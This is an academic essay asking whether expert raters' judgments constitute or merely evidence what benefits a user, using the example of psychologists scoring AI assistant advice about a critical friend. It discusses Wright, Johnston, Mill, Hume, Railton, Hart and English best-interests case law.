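A bolder defender would drop the a priori requirement. Water is H₂O, though nobody could have worked that out from understanding the word "water". Perhaps benefit is the tendency to win certain experts' approval, and we have to discover this too. Yates gives this approach some support. He doubts that an equation of the form "x is good if and only if certain people would judge that x is good" can ever be a priori, but thinks being good might still be a tendency to produce those judgments.

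So failing Wright's test doesn't refute the constitution version, but its defender then needs other evidence for it. The comparison with water suggests that this evidence would have to be explanatory. Being H₂O explains a great deal about how water behaves. A tendency to win psychologists' approval would explain very little about how the user's life goes after she talks to her friend. The friend's honesty and the length of the friendship would explain much more.

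The failure also doesn't prove that benefit is like shape. Wright thinks moral qualities resemble neither colours nor shapes. We can explain roughly how eyes and brains register shapes, but he sees no comparable explanation of how anyone registers moral value. Someone might say the same of benefit. It would then be puzzling how psychologists ever know what is good for the user, but it wouldn't follow that their verdicts make it good for her.

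### Johnston's objections

The philosopher Mark Johnston, whose ideas Wright drew on, doubts that even colour is judgment-dependent in Wright's sense. Johnston's "missing-explanation" argument begins with an everyday explanation:

1. John believes that the tomato is red because it is red.
2. Suppose, as Wright's test requires, that "the tomato is red" is equivalent a priori to "anyone in conditions C would judge that the tomato is red".
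3. If two claims are equivalent in this way, we can swap one for the other in a true explanation without turning it into nonsense.
4. The swap gives "John believes that the tomato is red because anyone in conditions C, including John, would judge that it is red".

This no longer gives the cause of John's belief. Johnston infers that the equivalence in step 2 is false. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how the argument would apply to Euthyphro, among others. If being pious were the same as being loved by the gods, "The gods love it because it is pious" would become "The gods love it because the gods love it".

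Philosophers have attacked the argument at different points. As Yates reports, Alexander Miller rejects step 3 because people who offer these equations don't claim that the two sides have the same content. Yates isn't convinced, since he can't see how anyone could know such an equation a priori unless the two sides did have the same content. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit accept step 3 but think the swap can leave a reasonable explanation. If someone asks why a tomato looks red this morning, "because it is the sort of thing that looks red" tells them a little, namely that odd lighting isn't the cause. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, blames the usual formulation of the equations and proposes another that escapes the argument. Johnston has replied to Menzies and Pettit, but the argument is still disputed, so it would be rash to rest the case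 against the constitution version on it alone.

It also fits the psychologists less well than it fits John, because any benefit of talking to the friend will come after they have given their scores and so can't have caused them. The message and the answers they read presumably caused the scores. A related difficulty applies better. Suppose the user asks why she should talk to her friend, and the assistant replies that psychologists tend to approve of it. That gives her a reason if she thinks psychologists can tell what is good for people. But if being good for her consists only in their approval, it is hard to see why she should care. Wright similarly observes that an act's tendency to produce moral feelings doesn't seem to give people the kind of reason that a moral judgment does.

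Johnston's other objection is that a belief that p could settle whether p is true only if the belief "already has some extension associated with it". The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. A psychologist's rating of 8 for benefit is a verdict about benefit, rather than about warmth or good prose, only if his concept of benefit already applies to some things and not to others. But if it does, his verdict can't determine which things those are, because that was settled before he gave it.

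The closest Wright's account comes to an answer is that he isn't trying to define "red" in other terms. The observer has to understand the word, but this doesn't require the colour of any particular tomato to be settled in advance. That answers the complaint that the equation is circular because "red" appears on both sides. It is less clear that it answers Johnston's question of how the observer's concept could have any content if nothing had yet settled what it applies to.

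The course notes give two replies to this problem, and neither helps much in the psychologists' case. First, a defender could replace the judgment with a response that doesn't involve the concept of benefit, just as nausea doesn't involve the concept of the nauseating. For welfare, the response might be gladness or relief. If the user's own gladness counts, the theory is subjective, and if the psychologists' gladness counts, the defender has to explain what it has to do with her welfare. Second, a defender could say that benefit and judgments about benefit depend on each other, and that neither is more basic. This is easier to believe, but it gives up the claim that the psychologists' verdicts settle what is good for her.

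### What happens when the judges change?

Suppose surgeons switched everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If being red is a matter of looking red to normal people, grass would then be red. Many philosophers think it would still be green and only look red. Yates accepts that it would be red, but is less sure about Blackburn's equivalent case for morality. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that wouldn't make it permissible, and Blackburn says it would mean only "that everybody has deteriorated".

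The usual remedy is to make the account rigid, so that it refers to the judges as they actually are. A non-rigid account refers to whoever is judging at the time. On Peter Railton's rigid version, a red thing is one that gives an impression of redness to normal humans "as they actually are", in actually normal circumstances. After the operation, grass would still be green, because it would still look green to people with the eyes and brains we have now.

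Suppose that psychologists today think talking to the friend is better for the user, and that this is true. The three kinds of standard then give different results in two cases:

| | Non-rigid standard | Rigid standard | Standard independent of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years, psychologists come to favour dropping critical friends | Dropping such friends becomes better | Talking is still better, and the later psychologists are wrong | Talking is still better, and the later psychologists are wrong |
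| It turns out that we misread today's psychologists, who favoured dropping such friends all along | Dropping them is better | Dropping them is better | Talking may still be better |

In the first case, the rigid standard is indistinguishable from an independent one, since later panels can be wrong about both. The second case shows that the rigid standard still depends on the opinions psychologists happen to hold now. If a developer permanently adopted the verdicts of this year's panel as the standard, later fashions would not change it, but it would still reflect this year's fashions.

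Railton argues against making *good* rigid. He imagines a future where people reproduce by cloning and nobody attaches importance to biological kinship. Ed is Ethan's clone, but they grew up apart, and neither knows they are kin when they share a taxi with a third person, Bill. Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. We might feel that Ed ought to talk to Ethan, his own kin, and a standard rigidly tied to our responses would make that better. From Ed's point of view, though, it is better to talk to Bill. Railton concludes that "good" works more like "bitter" than like "red", since what is bitter to one person can be sweet to another.

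This is a reason for a welfare standard to vary with the beneficiary, not with the panel. Talking to Bill is better for Ed because of what Ed is like and what he would get out of the conversation. An objective list theorist can accept that too, as long as fulfilling conversation is good for people in general. Yates also points out a problem with making what is good relative to a group's responses. If something is good for a population whenever its normal members approve of it, then cruelty to animals is good for any population whose normal members approve of it.

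Rigid standards also have a problem when there are two sets of judges. Sean Holland imagines that we call actions good only when people do them out of duty, while people on Twin Earth call actions good only when they have good consequences. If each word refers rigidly to its own speakers' responses, the two words have different meanings, and we aren't really disagreeing with the Twin-Earthlings. Two AI developers could end up in the same position. Suppose one hires psychologists who prize friendship, the other hires ones who prize achievement, and each defines "benefit" by its own panel. When the first says that talking would benefit the user and the second says that it wouldn't, both are right and neither contradicts the other. But the user, who has to decide what to do, would surely think they had given her conflicting advice.

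Mark LeBar has a reply to Holland that Yates finds promising. If the difference in temperament between the two planets justifies the difference in what people approve of, it would be chauvinistic to insist on our own responses. If it doesn't, we needn't worry that the Twin-Earthlings judge differently. This reply helps more with whole populations, whose own lives are at stake, than with two panels of psychologists judging the same user, because a difference between the psychologists' temperaments wouldn't justify a difference in what is good for her.

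### Three questions to ask of any panel

The test is whether a panel could be wrong even under good conditions, where "good" doesn't just mean that the panel gets the right answer. Mistakes under bad conditions don't settle the question, because almost any panel can be wrong when its members are tired or misinformed, just as people can misjudge colours at dusk. Three psychologists could be rested, honest and thorough and still misjudge a friendship, which suggests that their judgment reports a standard. It is harder to see how the world's fashion editors could all be wrong, after due consideration, about what is in fashion, so their judgment may create the standard. Whether anyone can appeal against a panel is a separate question, because a referee's decision can be both final and mistaken.

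One test is to ask whether the fact would change if the panel changed. Suppose three other psychologists replace the first three, or someone flatters the original three into reversing their scores. The assistant may then give different advice, but nothing has happened between the user and her friend to make talking a worse choice than it was. Because a rigid standard also stays the same when later judges change their minds, we should also ask what we would say if we learned that the present panel had thought otherwise all along. Anyone who would conclude that the panel was wrong doesn't believe that its opinions create the standard.

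One way to tell is to look at the reasons the experts give. A psychologist who gives "Talk to the friend" an 8 might mention that some of the criticisms are accurate, that the friendship has lasted since school, or that the user has taken criticism well before. A fashion editor can sensibly say that a coat is in fashion because all the other editors are wearing it. A psychologist can also defer to his colleagues if he thinks they know more about friendship than he does. But if each of three psychologists gave an 8 only because the other two had, none of them would have a reason to think that talking would do the user any good.

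## Did Mill, Hume and the ideal-adviser theorists let judges create value?

Some philosophers seem to have thought that the agreement of the right judges is itself the standard. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, called the joint verdict of good critics the true standard of beauty. About a century later Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, let people who had experienced two pleasures decide which was better. In the 1980s Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. A defender of the constitution version might cite all three in support.

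### Mill's competent judges

Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics called this a doctrine worthy only of pigs. Jeremy Bentham, in whose tradition Mill wrote, had lent support to the charge by claiming that the game of pushpin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity.

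To find out which of two pleasures is better, Mill asks people who have experienced and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would put up with more discontent to have it, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, then its quality matters far more than any difference in quantity. Mill thinks "there can be no appeal" from the judges' verdict, and when they disagree, the majority's judgment "must be admitted as final".

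A judge's choices don't always reveal this preference. Saunders points out in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that someone who loves poetry may be tired of it one evening and play pushpin. Mill also says that people often choose the nearer good out of weakness, even though they know it is the lesser one. He thinks people who loved poetry when young and later sank into idle pleasures don't count against poetry either, because they have lost the capacity to enjoy it and can no longer compare the two.

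By this test, the right people to ask about the user's friend would be those who have both kept a critical friend and dropped one, whether or not they hold a licence. A psychologist who had only ever had agreeable friends wouldn't qualify. The judges would also compare two ways of living rather than score her particular case. Su (2012), in *Mill's Distinction of Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, thinks Mill was describing general human experience rather than offering a way to measure pleasures on every occasion.

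Scholars disagree about whether the judges prefer poetry because it is better (the evidential reading) or whether their preference makes it better (the constitutive reading).

One passage in Mill strongly supports the constitutive reading. He introduces the test by imagining being asked what he means by a difference in quality, or "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another", and replies that the only possible answer is the preference of experienced people. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, accordingly treats this preference as Mill's definition of a higher pleasure.

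The definition doesn't explain why experienced people prefer what they do, so Millgram looks for the explanation in the psychology Mill took from his father. On that theory, a pleasant idea makes the ideas associated with it pleasant too, as when someone comes to love the neighbourhood where they had a happy childhood. Mill wanted liberty and security to remain higher pleasures even in a reformed society, and a record of past preferences couldn't assure him that they would. But if the preference is what makes a pleasure higher, Mill would have to accept the odd possibility that life in the reformed society would lead nearly everyone who knew both pleasures to prefer pushpin, and so make pushpin better than poetry.

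Most of the other passages fit the evidential reading better. Mill writes that people can give in to temptation while fully appreciating the "intrinsic superiority" of the higher pleasures. If a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates about whose life is better, that is because "they only know their own side of the question", which suggests there is something to know. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of David Brink's *Mill's Progressive Principles*, Brink takes Mill's appeals to desire and preference to be about how we know what is good. The review cites Mill's later remark that the "sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. Su makes a similar point about the judges who wouldn't trade a pleasure for any amount of another. Mill says their preference justifies us in ascribing a higher quality to the pleasure, which sounds like an inference,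 not a definition.

Mill's passage about pain may be the most telling. He asks how anyone could determine which of two pains is more acute except by asking people who have felt both. Since we already rely on such people about quantity, he says, we should hesitate less to rely on them about quality. People who have had both toothache and earache are the only ones in a position to know which hurts more, but their verdict doesn't make either one hurt more.

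Saunders thinks the majority rule also favours the evidential reading. If competent judges can disagree, some of them can be wrong, and then perhaps most of them can. Their verdict would be final in the way a highest court's is, since it can't be appealed but can still be mistaken. But people vote to set rules, as in a club, as well as to judge facts, as on a jury, and the majority rule alone doesn't show which kind of vote Mill had in mind.

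The evidential reading has a problem too. If the judges' preference doesn't make poetry the better pleasure, and poetry needn't give more pleasure, something else must make it better. Brink reads Mill as a perfectionist, roughly someone who thinks a good life consists in developing and using human capacities. On that view the judges have something to detect, but the view is hard to reconcile with the claim that only pleasure is desirable as an end. Saunders tries to make them consistent by distinguishing two senses of "pleasure". Punting can *give* someone pleasure, which is a feeling, or it can *be* one of their pleasures, which is an activity. If Mill meant activities, one pleasure can be better than another because of the abilities it uses. *Mill's Metaethical Non-cognitivism* (2017) finds important difficulties in both the evidential and the constitutive reading, and defends a third,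 "psychological" one.

Mill may never have made his views fully consistent, as Saunders concedes. But if he did mean that the judges' preference creates value, his view has a problem with judges in the minority. A man might have tried both poetry and pushpin, be able to enjoy both, and prefer pushpin. On that view, the majority's preference would make poetry the better pleasure for him too, and it is hard to see how other people's preferences could do that. If their preference is only evidence, he learns from it that most people who know both are glad to have poetry. He can reasonably take that into account, and he might still be an exception.

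### Hume's true judges

Hume thought that beauty is something people feel, not a quality in objects, which seems to imply that nobody's taste can be mistaken. Yet he also thought that anyone who rated the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton was as ridiculous as someone who thought a pond was as large as the ocean.

Hume's solution is that some people are better judges than others. A true judge has five marks: strong sense, delicacy of taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume concludes that the joint verdict of critics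 with all five marks is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Taken by itself, that sentence seems to make the verdict constitutive, and Hume's view of beauty supports this reading. If beauty isn't in the poem, it is unclear what the critics could be detecting. But Jeffrey Wieand thinks true judges can be wrong, so he denies that their verdict is the standard. Shelley (1994) explains in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste* that part of Wieand's evidence is that each kinsman missed what the other tasted. For Wieand, the real standard is what Hume calls the rules of art, which are general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. The judges' verdicts are a good guide to those rules.

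Shelley replies that the kinsmen aren't true judges. In Cervantes's version they only remark on the flavours of iron and leather. Hume has each of them say that the wine would be good but for one of the flavours, so each is partly wrong. Shelley suspects that Hume changed the story to show that even people with astonishing palates miss something, and so lack true delicacy. On this reading, true judges are ideal and never make mistakes.

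Hume asks for a joint verdict, even though one infallible judge would seem to be enough. Shelley attributes this to differences of taste that are nobody's fault. Hume says that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. If two people disagree about a poem and a true judge sides with one of them, the judge may simply share that person's temperament. That explanation becomes less plausible as more true judges take the same side.

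Other scholars think Hume had real critics in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the standard as the consensus of qualified judges from many periods and cultures, and notes that Hume never uses the phrase "ideal critics".

Even if Shelley is right that true judges can't be wrong, it doesn't follow that they create beauty, just as an infallible psychologist need not create benefit. Hume says that certain qualities in objects are "fitted by nature" to produce the relevant feelings. Saunders infers that a work is better if it is better fitted to please the human mind, and that the critics' verdict only shows us which works are. The story of the wine fits this reading, since the key was in the cask before anyone tasted the wine. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have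 been harder to prove.

On Saunders's reading, beauty still depends on attitudes, because creatures with very different minds might get nothing from Milton. But it depends on what human beings are disposed to enjoy, and a panel of critics can be mistaken about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Hume thought of beauty as a tendency to please, partly because he denies that judgments of taste are true or false. If that doubt is right, the critics have better feelings than other people but not truer ones, and "evidence" only loosely describes what they provide.

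Hume also has to explain how to recognise a true judge. Many readers have accused him of arguing in a circle, by defining good art as what good critics approve and good critics as people who approve good art. Wieand answers that this is only a problem about knowledge, since the critics' verdicts could still make things beautiful even if nobody could tell who the critics were. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, objects that we would then have no reason to believe there was a standard. Windsor argues instead that Hume can identify good art without the critics, by whether it lasts. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later still pleased them in Paris and London, so a person's response to Homer is evidence of that person's taste.

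A developer could hire psychologists in a similar way, by testing how well candidates judge old friendships whose effects are already well known. This avoids the circle because the candidates' verdicts didn't determine how those friendships turned out.

Hume's theory is about beauty, and it is easier to believe that beauty depends on what pleases people than that a friendship is good for the user because it pleases psychologists. Hume writes that "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend", looking for a temperament like our own. If he is right about friends, three psychologists who would all enjoy this friend's company might just share a temperament that the user lacks.

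### Railton's ideal adviser

Railton gives attitudes a constitutive role more openly. On his theory, your good is what you would want your actual self to want if you had full and vivid information about yourself and your situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and will find milk hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him.

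The theory's standard is what a fully informed version of the user would want for the actual user, rather than for herself, because the two can need different things. The informed version would already know which of her friend's criticisms were accurate, so she might gain little from discussing them. But she might well want the actual user, who doesn't know, to have that conversation.

So an idealised attitude does constitute the good here, but it is the beneficiary's own. Reversing the psychologists' scores wouldn't change what the user would want for herself if she knew everything about the friendship. Railton also qualifies the theory in a way that makes even the ideal adviser more like a witness. He says that Lonnie should have clear fluids ultimately because of the state of his body and circumstances, not because an informed Lonnie would have a certain wish.

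Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way such theories need. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends partly on knowing little about the alternatives. Someone who remembered years in a big city couldn't experience life in a secluded religious community as its members do. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear how anyone with so many conflicting memories would judge. The objection also challenges Mill's confidence that Socrates knows both sides, since Socrates has surely enjoyed some foolish pleasures but may not know what it is like to be a contented fool.

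A defender of Railton can answer that most choices don't require this much. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, and the user's adviser needs to know how two versions of one friendship would go. The answer is less convincing for the orphan in the monastery, who has to choose between whole lives.

Connie Rosati asked why the actual person should care what the adviser wants. Someone who had absorbed that much information might have changed beyond recognition. If a user could foresee how each of her friendships would end, she might become detached about friends in general and not much mind whether her actual self kept this one. The actual user could reasonably regard the adviser's view as a stranger's opinion.

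The usual reply is that the adviser has to consider the person with her present character and limits, and that people often take advice from those who are very unlike them. But they normally do so because they think the adviser can see what is good for them. If that is why the informed user should be listened to, then something was good for the actual user before the adviser wanted it, and the adviser's wish is again evidence of that good. Rosati later explored a different solution, which requires the person as she is now to care about what she would want under the ideal conditions. The adviser's authority would then come from the person's present attitudes, which leaves even less room for a panel to create her good.

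### Actual judges and perfect ones

A defender of the constitution version could still apply the idealisation to experts. On this view, talking to the friend is better for the user because a perfect panel of psychologists would approve of it. The panel's members know everything about both women, have Hume's five marks, and have lived both with and without critical friends.

The three psychologists the developer hired read only one message and two draft answers, so their rating of 8 is at best an estimate of what the perfect panel would say, and it may be a bad one. Even if a perfect panel's verdicts create benefit, then, actual verdicts are only evidence of it, just as they are on an objective list theory.

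Even a modest idealisation has the same effect. If the standard is what these same three psychologists would say after another hour with the user's messages, their present scores can be wrong, because they might change their minds. A defender who wants the actual scores to create benefit has to give up idealisation altogether. Then whatever the psychologists wrote down would be right, even if they had misread the message or confused the two answers. Mill, Hume and Railton avoid this sort of result by not counting people's attitudes just as they are. Mill excludes people who can no longer enjoy poetry, Hume excludes prejudiced critics, and Railton supplies the facts that Lonnie is missing.

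Idealising the judges doesn't make a theory of welfare objective. An objective list theorist will still disagree with Railton about a user who wouldn't care about friendship even if she were fully informed. But both could hire the same three psychologists. The objective list theorist would ask them how well each answer serves friendship and the other goods on the list, and Railton would ask them what the user would want for herself if she knew what they know. Railton could partly check their judgment by telling the user some of what they know and seeing whether she changes her mind.

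## Does giving experts the final word make their verdict correct?

At some point a developer has to stop checking the psychologists' scores and train the model on the ones it has. The 8 for "Talk to the friend" is then final, because it determines what the model will learn and nobody will revise it. Mill gave his experienced judges the same authority when he allowed no appeal from them. But having the final word doesn't by itself make the answer the psychologists prefer the better one.

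### The scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined a similar inference in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some lawyers had argued that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart compared the courts to the scorer in a game.

People can play many games without a scorer by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they usually agree about the result. If arguments keep interrupting play, they may appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer's job is to apply the rule the players were already using. If he misses a ball that crossed the line, the players have to carry on without the goal, but they can still say he made a mistake.

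Hart then imagined a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. No ruling in this game can be mistaken, because the score doesn't depend on what happens to the ball. People might also say "the score is what the scorer says" about an ordinary game, but there it only specifies whose ruling counts.

A final ruling has effects even when it is wrong. If a referee awards a goal for a ball that never crossed the line, the goal goes into the record and the team may win the cup, but the ruling doesn't change where the ball went. In the same way, the psychologists' scores make "Talk to the friend" the winning answer, and the model will give more advice like it, but the scores don't make this friendship any more worth keeping.

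Hart saw that an ordinary game can turn into scorer's discretion. Players can put up with a few bad rulings and still be playing the same game, but if the scorer regularly ignores the rule and everyone goes along with it, at some point they are playing a different one. Similarly, the psychologists could stop thinking about the four goods and start rewarding a pleasant tone. If the developer kept using their scores, the training would then have a new scoring rule. Accepting a new practice can change what counts as a goal, since there are no goals apart from the game, but it can't change what is good for people, who needed friends before anyone trained a model.

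### Two orders to a sergeant

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner 2011) sets out a related distinction between kinds of discretion, drawn by Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant may have to decide whether two years of fighting count for more than ten quiet years in barracks. He has discretion in a weak sense, since he has to use judgment but can still choose the wrong men. If the lieutenant instead tells him to take any five men, he has strong discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard for him to meet. Dworkin adds that a sergeant with strong discretion can still choose foolishly, for example by taking five men with broken legs, even though he would be obeying the order.

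Dworkin also mentions another weak sense of discretion, in which nobody can review or reverse the decision. This has nothing to do with whether there is a standard:

| | Someone can overrule the decision | Nobody can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| There is a standard | A trial judge decides which treatment is best for a patient | A scorer applies the scoring rule |
| There is no standard | A sergeant picks any five men, and the lieutenant may swap one | The scorer in "scorer's discretion" names a score |

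The sergeant who has to find his five most experienced men must use judgment, and he could still pick the wrong five if the lieutenant were away and nobody could correct him. People who think that experts create the standard often infer that the psychologists have strong discretion because they have to use judgment and nobody will overrule them, but the sergeant's case shows that this doesn't follow.

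Shiner doubts that the sergeant is a good model for judges, because a sergeant takes orders from someone above him, whereas courts are part of the law and help to develop it. The model suits the psychologists better, because a developer hired them and gave them a list of goods. The developer asked them how well each answer served friendship, which is like ordering the sergeant to pick the five most experienced men. If it had asked them to give high scores to whichever answers they liked, they would have had strong discretion, but their scores would not have been estimates of what was good for the user's friendship.

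### Core and penumbra

Someone who accepts all this about clear cases may still think that experts create the standard in unclear ones. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the unclear ones its penumbra. He thought every rule would have a penumbra because lawmakers can't foresee every case, and so haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. People who banned cars to keep the park quiet may never have considered whether a child's fun is worth a little noise. Hart thought that when such a case arises, the judge has to choose, and so makes some new law. In a postscript published in 1994, he still credited judges with "a limited law-creating discretion".

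"Friendship" has borderline cases too. A woman who sat with the user in hospital for a week and still phones every Sunday is her friend, and a man who invents debts to get money out of her isn't. The colleague she has lunch with but never sees outside work is harder to classify, as is the man she has played chess with online for six years but never met. Perhaps the psychologists report a standard in the clear cases and create one for the colleague and the chess partner.

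This is a much smaller claim than the constitution version. On this claim, the psychologists would still be wrong to call the swindler a good friend. It also requires that the edges of the gap not depend on the psychologists. If a case fell into the gap whenever they said so, they could put the swindler there too, and their scoring would be scorer's discretion.

The smaller claim also confuses applying the word "friend" with having the benefit of friendship. Suppose the psychologists agree to count the chess partner as a friend. That could be a sensible decision about how to score answers, much as a town council might amend its ban to allow toy cars. The council's vote settles whether toy cars may enter the park, because the council has the authority to permit them. But the psychologists' vote doesn't make the chess partner do the user any more good. If it was indeterminate whether she had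 the good of friendship with him, agreeing to use the word more broadly doesn't give her more of that good.

Shiner thinks the picture of a gap misled Hart. A judge without a clear rule can compare the new case with earlier ones, which limit what the judge can reasonably decide even if they don't dictate the result. Only someone who thinks all reasoning is deduction would call this a gap. A psychologist can likewise ask what the chess partner has in common with the woman who phones on Sundays, such as whether he would notice if the user stopped playing and whether she would tell the user bad news. The psychologist can make these comparisons carelessly, so there is still something to get wrong. Hart replied that comparisons may postpone the choice but don't always remove it.

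### Missing weights

A list can also be silent on how much one good counts against another, as Fletcher's is. In the invented table, all four goods counted equally and "Talk to the friend" won. Suppose instead that health has a weight of *h* and the other three goods share the rest equally. Ending the friendship scored 6 for health and an average of 10/3 on the other goods, and talking scored 5 and an average of 23/3. So ending the friendship wins only if

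6h + (10/3)(1 − h) > 5h + (23/3)(1 − h)

This requires *h* to exceed 13/16, or about 81%, so health would have to count more than four times as much as knowledge, friendship and achievement together. Even if nothing fixes the exact weights, a psychologist who understood the scores would therefore have little freedom about which answer to prefer.

Other choices are closer. Suppose a third draft advises the user to see her friend less often. It scores 8 for health and 4 for friendship, while talking scores 5 and 8, and the drafts are equal on the other goods. Seeing the friend less is better if health carries more than 4/7, or about 57%, of the two goods' combined weight. Now suppose that any weight for health between 40% and 70% is reasonable and that there is no more exact truth about it. Then neither answer is better than the other. They aren't exactly equal either, because a small improvement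 to one of two equal answers would make it better. Here, raising the health score for seeing her less from 8 to 8.5 would only lower the threshold to about 53%, which is still within the range.

On one view of such cases, no answer is correct and the experts merely choose. They are like a sergeant who needs five men and has seven with the same experience. His choice of which two to leave behind may be final, but it doesn't make them less experienced than the others. Similarly, if the psychologists choose "Talk to the friend", their choice doesn't make that answer better than seeing her less. This view doesn't help the constitution version, because it implies that a psychologist who claims that talking is definitely better is mistaken.

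Alternatively, there may be a true weight that nobody knows. Dworkin thought that judges are still bound by principles when the rules don't settle a case, so even a hard case usually has a right answer. If welfare is like that, the psychologists can be wrong in the gap as well as outside it, though they may never find out.

Whichever view is right, somebody has to choose, and it isn't obvious that the psychologists should. Their training helps them predict how a strained friendship will affect the user's sleep, but it may not help them decide how much sleep she should give up for a friend. The user seems to have a better claim to decide that, since she will live with the result. If her priorities determine the choice, what is best for her will depend partly on her own attitudes rather than the psychologists'.

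### Accepted medical opinion

Under English law, an adult who is able to decide may refuse medical treatment. Lord Mustill explained in the House of Lords' *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993) that doctors must obey even if the refusal is, on any objective view, against the patient's best interests. Patients therefore have the final legal word about their own bodies, even though they can be wrong about what is good for them.

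Some adults can't make such decisions, for example because of a severe learning disability, so others must act in their "best interests". That phrase is at least as open to interpretation as "friendship". Shiner adopts the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's point that lawmakers who use terms like "fair" or "reasonable" in a rule give much of their power to whoever applies it. For "best interests", the courts had to decide whether doctors or judges would have that power.

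In the 1957 negligence case *Bolam*, a judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. *Doctor Knows Best?* (1995) finds this test ambiguous. It could mean that the court decides what reasonable care is and treats accepted practice as evidence, or that the medical profession sets the standard, so that a doctor who follows an accepted practice can't be negligent.

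Courts readily treated the usual practices of other professions as mere evidence. They held solicitors in Hong Kong liable for a loss even though the solicitors had followed the usual local method of transferring property. Judges usually deferred more to doctors, but in a 1968 case, a doctor had failed to give penicillin to a patient he knew was infected, and the patient developed septicaemia. Other doctors testified that they might have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because penicillin was cheap and easy to give and there was no good reason to leave it out.

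In *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually called *Re F*, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, brought the *Bolam* test into decisions about best interests. F was 36, had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14, and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. Her doctors believed pregnancy would be disastrous for her and proposed to sterilise her. By the time the case reached the Lords, nobody disputed that this was in her best interests. The question was whether the law allowed it when she couldn't consent.

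The House of Lords held that doctors may treat such a patient if the treatment is in her best interests, and that an operation meets this standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept it. The Court of Appeal had thought this test, known as the *Bolam* test, too lax, because an operation can be unnecessary without being negligent. Lord Donaldson had said there that if a significant minority of doctors opposed an operation, that would count seriously against it. In the House of Lords, Lord Brandon replied that a stricter test would deprive these patients of treatment that other people could have. Lord Bridge didn't want doctors to risk being sued whether or not they treated a patient.

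The *Bolam* test comes close to treating expert opinion as what makes a treatment in someone's best interests. It allows for two responsible bodies of doctors who disagree, and *Doctor Knows Best?* objects that the patient then has two sets of best interests. It can't be in her best interests both to have an operation and not to have it. The test also led to an odd difference by age. A judge decided whether sterilising a 17-year-old girl was in her best interests. Once she turned 18, it was enough that a doctor thought so and had respectable support from other doctors, although her birthday needn't have changed her welfare.

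The judges in *Re F* accepted that doctors could be wrong about a patient's best interests. Lord Brandon said that an operation is lawful if it is in the patient's best interests and unlawful if it isn't, and that a court's declaration only establishes which. Lord Goff rejected a proposal that the court should simply follow an independent second opinion when it supported sterilisation, saying that an expert's opinion has to be "weighed and judged by the court", even on a matter of judgment rather than science. He also recalled a 1976 case in which a judge found that sterilising a young girl wasn't in her interests, although a highly qualified doctor and a caring mother had wanted it.

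The judges' stated reasons for using the *Bolam* test were also mostly about its effects. They wanted patients to get treatment and doctors to be able to give it without fear of being sued. These are good reasons not to punish a doctor for a respectable mistake, but they don't show that respectable doctors are always right.

### No single right answer

Four years later, in *Bland*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson went further. Tony Bland had been in a persistent vegetative state for more than three years and would never regain consciousness. His doctors wanted to stop feeding him through a tube, and all five judges agreed that they could. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that there would be "no single 'right' answer" to whether continuing was in the patient's best interests. One doctor might believe that a patient is entitled to stay alive whatever the quality of his life, while another might see no benefit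 in a life the patient was unaware of. In his view, the court needed only to be satisfied that the doctor's view was reasonable, sincere, and supported by respectable medical opinion.

Lord Mustill thought that once a judge had removed errors of logic, weighing the remaining factors was a matter of personal choice, which a judge was no better equipped to make than anyone else. The Independent's law report summarised another of the judgments as leaving the principles to judges but the decisions, in the end, to "the doctors themselves".

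Both remarks fit the view that in a gap nobody is correct and someone has to choose. If there is no right answer about Tony Bland, then his doctors' answer isn't right either, and the law merely lets them act on it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson also linked the court's limited role to an accident of history. Until 1960, English courts could make decisions for adults who lacked capacity. They lost this power through a new statute and the withdrawal of a royal warrant, though some suspected that Parliament hadn't intended this. He acknowledged that with this power, the court would have had to decide for itself what was in Bland's best interests. Losing it explains why the decision fell to the doctors, but it can hardly have changed what was good for Bland.

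### The judge, not the doctor

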